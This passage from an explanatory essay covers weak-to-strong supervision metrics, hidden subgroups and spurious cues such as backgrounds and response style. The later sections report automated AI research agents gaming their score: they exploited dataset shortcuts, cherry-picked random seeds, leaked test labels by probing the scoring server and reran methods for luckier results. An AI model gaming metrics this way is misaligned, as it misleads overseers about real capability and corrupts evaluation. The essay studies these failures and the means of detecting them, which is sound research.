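Domino's most typical images would give a useful hint about the background, but accuracy on its whole discovered group would be almost useless for estimating accuracy on the conflict group. Konforti and colleagues' own method did much better, with 78% to 83% on the first measure and 70% to 76% on the second. It requires a model that first predicts named features of an image, and the background was one of those features, so the result doesn't show that the method could find a cue nobody had thought to name. The method also searches only among the model's errors, where conflict images are much more common than in the full dataset.

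#### From a cluster to a correct explanation

Someone still has to work out what the discovered cases have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of images on which an object detector had done badly and asked them to describe where it failed. The researchers then found new images that fit each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

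By this standard, 73% of descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random selections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and random selection was statistically significant. Descriptions of groups that looked coherent, where at least 15 of the 20 images shown fit the description, were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot. The three people who saw each group all agreed on a description only a quarter of the time.

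A coherent group can mislead because the search method selects images the model got wrong. Ten misclassified photographs of trains in snow don't show that the detector fails on snowy trains in general, because it may have recognized hundreds of others. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovery as a source of hypotheses and proposes a separate tool that finds every case that matches a description.

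Searching through many possible groups also makes chance findings likely. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure to filter them out. It compares error rates inside and outside each candidate group on one part of the data, and uses randomly shuffled group labels to estimate how large a difference chance could produce. A candidate that passes this test must then show a difference of at least ten points in the same direction on the rest of the data.

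The procedure found a difficulty that the researchers had built into a set of test questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of these questions wrong when they required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise. The procedure confirmed no failing groups on two public benchmarks, but it would probably have missed moderate ones. In simulations with 160 examples, it confirmed a true ten-point difference only 3.3% of the time, and it reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points. Finding no failing group in a small test set is therefore weak evidence that the student has none.

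Discovered groups can still reveal larger accuracy gaps than the available labels do. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across discovered groups of patients, a wider range than across groups based on recorded information. Part of this range may be due to differences in how common the disease was, and only 8 of the 17 groups differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining patients. The discovered groups can also depend on the random seed, so *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages results over several seeds.

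### Failing subgroups inside labeled groups

Even correct group labels can be too coarse. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognized subgroups within a labeled class. They studied a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

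The model did worst on pneumothorax patients without a chest drain. A drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so these patients were untreated and in the most danger. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected those cases. Splitting the results by diagnosis would not have revealed the problem, because patients with and without a drain all had pneumothorax. A radiologist noticed it while reviewing the model's errors.

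Simple clustering could also have helped identify the drains, which appeared in 17% of cases in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error cluster. The same method failed on limb X-rays, where metal hardware was about equally common in both clusters. Labeling subgroups in advance is more reliable but covers only the ones someone has thought of.

Waterbirds may contain such subgroups too. Konforti and colleagues found that their model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone didn't explain its errors. In one cluster of errors, the model had wrongly identified landbirds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so size is a second cue. A student could do reasonably well on landbirds on water as a whole and still fail on the larger ones.

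### Different groupings, different worst groups

Dividing groups further can reveal failures that a group's average hides, but for the same model it can also lower worst-group accuracy and can never raise it. A group's accuracy is the weighted mean of its subgroups' accuracies, so the worst subgroup's accuracy can't be higher than the group's. If every case were its own group, any model with at least one error would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

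Smaller groups also have noisier scores. The table shows the expected worst-group accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 80% in every group:

| Division of the test set | Images per group | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups, as in Waterbirds | 451 | 78% |
| Four groups, as in BFFHQ | 198 | 77% |
| The BFFHQ groups, each split in half at random | 99 | 74% |
| 81 combinations of object and background, as in ImageNet-9 | 10 | 46% |

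These differences come from the test, since the model is equally good in every row. Worst-group accuracies are therefore comparable only when they are measured on the same groups, and preferably on the same images.

Two reasonable groupings of the same size can also disagree. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training data so that pacemakers predicted the diagnosis, and made this cue more reliable for one sex than the other. They then tested the model on data with the same skew and on balanced data:

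| Test data | Overall accuracy | Worst group, by pacemaker | Worst group, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed like the training data | 89.8% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Balanced | 65.9% | 55.4% | 63.3% |

On skewed data, the larger problem appears to be the gap between the sexes, but the model was relying on pacemakers, a cue that worked less often for one sex. On balanced data, the cue was useless for both sexes, and the gap between patients with and without pacemakers grew from 6 to 22 points. A gap between two groups is therefore good evidence of a problem but weak evidence of its cause.

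Mistaking the cause of bias can lead to the wrong remedy. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models on four datasets, using different groupings to reduce bias. Groupings that combined the cue with the true label raised AUC by more than 0.07 in some cases, and other groupings lowered it by up to 0.08. Grouping by the second attribute, which was sex in the X-ray data, worsened overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

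That grouping didn't even help the groups it was based on. Averaged over two training methods, accuracy on the worse-off group was 69.4% when the training groups were based on the second attribute, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training and 77.9% when they were based on the cue and the label. Alloula and colleagues kept the evaluation groups fixed, so these results concern the groups used in training.

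Worst-group accuracy can seem arbitrary because it depends on how the test examples are grouped, but average accuracy also depends on the mix of examples in the test set, which is easier to overlook. The best way to make the grouping less arbitrary is to choose the groups before seeing the student's results, base them on a cue that could plausibly have misled the supervisor, and set a minimum group size. Groups found afterward can still be informative if new data confirms them.

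### When the true labels are doubtful

All of these measures count a prediction as right when it matches the reference label, and those labels may be less accurate for some groups than for others. In the limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, the labels marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for joint disease. Labeling errors may account for some of that difference.

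Random label errors do less damage to PGR than to accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, suppose a share e of a group's labels are wrong, independently of the models' errors. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e) a.

If 20% of a group's labels are wrong, true accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90% for the supervisor, student and ceiling model would be measured as 50%, 62% and 74%. The group PGR is 50% either way, because every difference shrinks by the same factor. But the worst group could change, since a group with a true accuracy of 90% would score 74%, below a group with a true accuracy of 80% whose labels are correct.

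Systematic label errors are more dangerous. Suppose the people who wrote the reference labels were misled by the same cue as the supervisor in 20% of conflict cases. A student that was always right would score 80% on those cases, while one that copied their mistakes exactly would score 100%. Both worst-group accuracy and PGR could then be higher for the worse student.

On tasks that people can't check at all, nobody has reference labels good enough to calculate accuracy for any group. It may still be possible to test whether a student relies on a suspected cue by changing the cue without changing the right answer. If a student calls the same bird a waterbird when the background is water and a landbird when it is land, one of those answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. If its answer changes for 30% of birds, its accuracy over both versions is at most 85%. This test misses cases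 where the student is wrong both times, and it works only for cues that someone has identified and can change.

Experts could also spend a long time checking a small sample. With 100 conflict cases and an accuracy of 60%, the 95% confidence interval would extend almost ten points either way, so they could detect a large failure but not a modest one. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from similar tasks that people can check. This assumes that the student responds to the cue in the same way on both sets of tasks.

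## Choosing and tuning methods by the headline number

Researchers use PGR to choose methods as well as to describe results. They try several training methods, settings and stopping points, and keep whichever scores highest. A small omission in what PGR measures can therefore determine which student they keep.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between the student from case A, with 90% accuracy on majority cases and 30% on conflict cases, and another student with 89% and 45%. If 5% of cases are conflict cases, their average accuracies are 87.0% and 86.8%, and their PGRs are 0.70 and 0.68. Choosing the student with the higher PGR gains one percentage point on majority cases but loses 15 on conflict cases. It also means rejecting a student that does better than its supervisor on conflict cases for one that does worse than its supervisor.

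Choosing the method with the highest score also favors lucky measurements. If 150 methods all had a true PGR of 0.50, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.63 on average. If the winner were retested on new data, its expected score would be 0.50. But retesting would not expose a method that relies on a shortcut if the shortcut also worked on the new data.

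### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's April 2026 study shows what happens when a search optimizes PGR very hard. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. They built three sets of yes-or-no tasks, each with a test on similar data and a test on different data:

| Task | Training and similar test data | Different test data |
|---|---|---|
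| Choose the better of two chat responses | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Judge whether a math solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions |
| Judge whether code is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers spent seven days on the chat task, tuning four methods from earlier work, including training on all the weak labels and training only on the confident ones. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked on the same task for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings and code with each other. Their best PGR was 0.97.

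Each agent started from a different, loosely worded research direction. According to Anthropic, agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human result.

The agents had no true labels for the training or test data, but they could submit predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts on data that guided the search. The 0.23 is also a maximum, but from a much smaller search.

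Transfer to other tasks is better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to math and code, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The other method reached 0.75 on math but lowered performance on code. It relied on answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much less accurate on code than on math.

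A trial in Anthropic's production training, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, raised the score on a held-out evaluation of chat preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the full account, the trial used a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method. The trial is therefore little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's own judgments was too crude, because they asked only for a one-token choice between two responses.

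### Shortcuts in the math and code tasks

The agents found several ways to score well without the supervisor's labels or the student's abilities. On math, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and one agent skipped the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer every time. On code, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's writing style would dominate. The agents grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked.

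PGR doesn't separate these shortcuts from learning, because it compares only the scores of the three models. Suppose the supervisor judges 60% of math solutions correctly and the ceiling model 85%. If trusting the most common answer gives the right verdict on 80% of solutions, a student that follows this rule has a PGR of 0.80 without having learned to check any reasoning. It misjudges the other 20%, its conflict cases, which could include a large share of the solutions the ceiling model judges correctly.

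In the Waterbirds examples, a student picks up the cue from its training data, whereas here the cue came from the search. The agents couldn't see the true labels, but they could tell from each PGR whether a pattern predicted those labels, so information about the labels entered their methods through the score.

Methods that exploited patterns in the math and code data also scored well on the harder test problems, where the same patterns held. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, which they considered harder to exploit this way, and kept math and code for testing transfer. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the tasks.

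#### Lucky seeds and leaked labels

Some agents exploited the score. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. It kept the model with the highest PGR, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

Agents also extracted true labels from the server. When an agent changes its answer to one test question and leaves the rest alone, PGR rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a test of 1,000 questions, five labels could add at most half a point of accuracy, but the same method would work for every question.

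Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and they recommend testing methods found this way on entirely new datasets.

### Style against substance in RM-Bench

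Chat preferences also have a well-known spurious cue, which is style. Reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models, often give higher scores to long, neatly formatted answers, even wrong ones. One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, favored students whose choices were confident and stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. A student that always chose the longer response would pass this check perfectly. There is no evidence that any student did so, but the check couldn't have ruled it out.

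Part of the test data could. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response. In most of the benchmark, the same model wrote both, so the writing doesn't give away which is better. They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

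| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, while the incorrect response does in hard ones, which are therefore the conflict cases. A model that judged only by style would get every easy comparison right, every hard one wrong and about half of the normal ones right, for an average of 50%.

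Three of the 20 reward models with the highest averages show how much the average leaves out:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork has the highest average but does worse than guessing on hard comparisons, scoring 28.4% on the hard math ones. Choosing Nemotron instead would lower the average by 0.6 points and raise accuracy on hard comparisons by 9.5 points. SOLAR's accuracy on its weakest subset is higher than any other model's accuracy on its own weakest subset. SOLAR's weakest subset is the easy one, so it may be slightly biased against elaborate style.

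The choice can affect the models that developers train with these scores. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models and the chat models trained with them, and found that the chat models relied less on style when their reward models were more accurate on hard chat comparisons. Four reward models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

#### What a split would show

Wen and colleagues report a single PGR for each method on each task. They don't split the chat result by data source or by RM-Bench's three levels, so their results don't show how the students did when style and correctness conflicted.

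The overall PGR does limit how badly the best student could have done on hard comparisons, provided that it comes from pooled accuracies and the student doesn't beat the ceiling model on the other comparisons. By the lower bound derived earlier, an overall PGR of 0.97 would then imply a PGR of at least 0.70 on hard comparisons if these made up 10% of the total gap between supervisor and ceiling. If they made up only 3%, the PGR on them could be zero. The published results don't give that share.

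A useful breakdown would give the accuracy of the supervisor, student and ceiling model on easy, normal and hard comparisons. The ceiling model learned from human preferences, which may reward style, so it could be as poor a reference on hard comparisons as the one in case C. Scoring the best human-tuned student on the same comparisons would show whether accuracy rose as much on hard comparisons as on easy ones when the score rose from 0.23 to 0.97. Anthropic has released the code and datasets, so other researchers could run this test.

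### Selecting by average or by worst group

Research on spurious correlations has measured what selection by average accuracy costs. *Just Train Twice* tuned three methods that try to protect the worst group without group labels in training. The researchers chose the settings once by average accuracy on validation data, which they had kept out of training, and once by worst-group accuracy. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies on test data:

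| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Ordinary training, tuned for worst-group accuracy, reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All six results tuned for average accuracy were lower. On these datasets, the tuning measure therefore mattered more than whether the method was ordinary training or one designed to help the worst group.

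*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for such losses. Validation data often contains the same spurious cue as the training data, so a model that exploits the cue scores well on both. Using average accuracy to decide when to stop can also end training too early. In the paper's Waterbirds experiment, the network first learned to rely on the background. As it unlearned this, accuracy on conflict images rose, but accuracy on the majority fell for a time and lowered the average. A researcher who stopped training when the average started to fall would keep the more biased network.

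They measure the loss with a ratio they call the *price of unawareness*. It is the highest worst-group accuracy among the tested settings, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that selecting by the average does not lower worst-group accuracy. If the models tuned for the worst group are taken as the best available, the ratios in the table range from 1.2 to 3.2.

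Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested rules for when to stop training that require no group labels. They compared each rule with an ideal one that always stops at the highest worst-group test accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost:

| Stop when this is highest on validation data | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Mean over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
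| Accuracy with classes weighted equally | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| ROC AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy needs only the true labels, and it avoided most of the loss. It probably works because the worst group often belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. It would help much less in many weak-to-strong experiments. If the two answers are equally common and the cue misleads equally often in both directions, accuracy on each class is about the same as accuracy on the whole test set. In chat comparisons, the classes are just "first response" and "second response", so a bias toward long answers would not make accuracy differ between them.

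### Information an overseer may lack

Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which a real overseer may not have. Much of the research on spurious correlations assumes that someone has them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, for example, chose the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that otherwise use no group information. Such results show what a method can achieve when its settings are chosen using group labels, and an overseer without them might do much worse.

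Even an overseer with group labels may have too few conflict cases to use the labels well. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods with scarce data and a strong spurious cue that was also present in the validation set. This left so few minority examples that choosing models and settings became unreliable. An automated tool for finding the groups also performed poorly when the minority was very small.

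The objection applies at least as strongly to PGR, because an overseer who can't check the student's work can't calculate PGR. Selecting by PGR is therefore no more realistic than selecting by worst-group accuracy, although worst-group accuracy also requires someone to know the cue.

An overseer with only pseudolabels could select the student that agrees with them most often, but this favors students that imitate the supervisor. If the supervisor judges birds only by their background, a student that copies it agrees with every pseudolabel. On data with the Waterbirds training mix, a student that identifies every bird correctly agrees with only 95% of the pseudolabels, so the overseer would select the student that copies the supervisor.

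A small set of carefully checked cases may be enough for tuning. *Just Train Twice* reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when tuned on just 119 validation images, but only 76.0% with about 60. The Waterbirds validation set shows each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so about half of those 119 images were conflict cases. A random sample of 119 images drawn from the training mix would include about six.

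Researchers have also tried to infer the groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses a trained model to divide the validation set into parts with different mixes of groups, and selects by accuracy on the worst part. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) also uses inferred groups to decide when to stop training. It reports that many competing methods did worse than ordinary training on CelebA when the stopping point was chosen by average accuracy.

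These approaches would be harder to use with pseudolabels, because the cases that are hardest for a student to fit may be ones where the student is right and the supervisor is wrong.

### A headline that one failure can sink

Anthropic's researchers changed the headline score in a follow-up study in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train models, without a weak supervisor, to reduce ten problems, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). On each of three to five benchmarks per problem, they measured the fraction by which training closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. This measure has the same form as PGR but uses different reference points.

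The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares (the nth root of the product of all n). If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary mean is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes nothing on the third, or makes the model worse there, the ordinary mean can still be around 60%, but the overall score is zero. The agents also saw each benchmark's score, so they could tell where a method had failed.

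An experiment with a single benchmark shows why this helps. The agents closed 70.9% of the gap on one test of prompt injection, in which a model must ignore instructions hidden in the material it processes. On two other prompt injection tests, which they had not optimized for, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimized for a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

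When the agents optimized several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. High scores still exaggerated some differences between methods. For deception, Chen and colleagues had another model audit four methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer. The method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. The winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, which they say biases its benchmark score upward.

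The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a higher score. No other kind of cheating reached the top three on any ranking.

The geometric mean protects only against failures that have their own benchmark. Each benchmark's score is still an average over its cases, so a method can score well on every benchmark while failing on the same kind of rare case in each. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.
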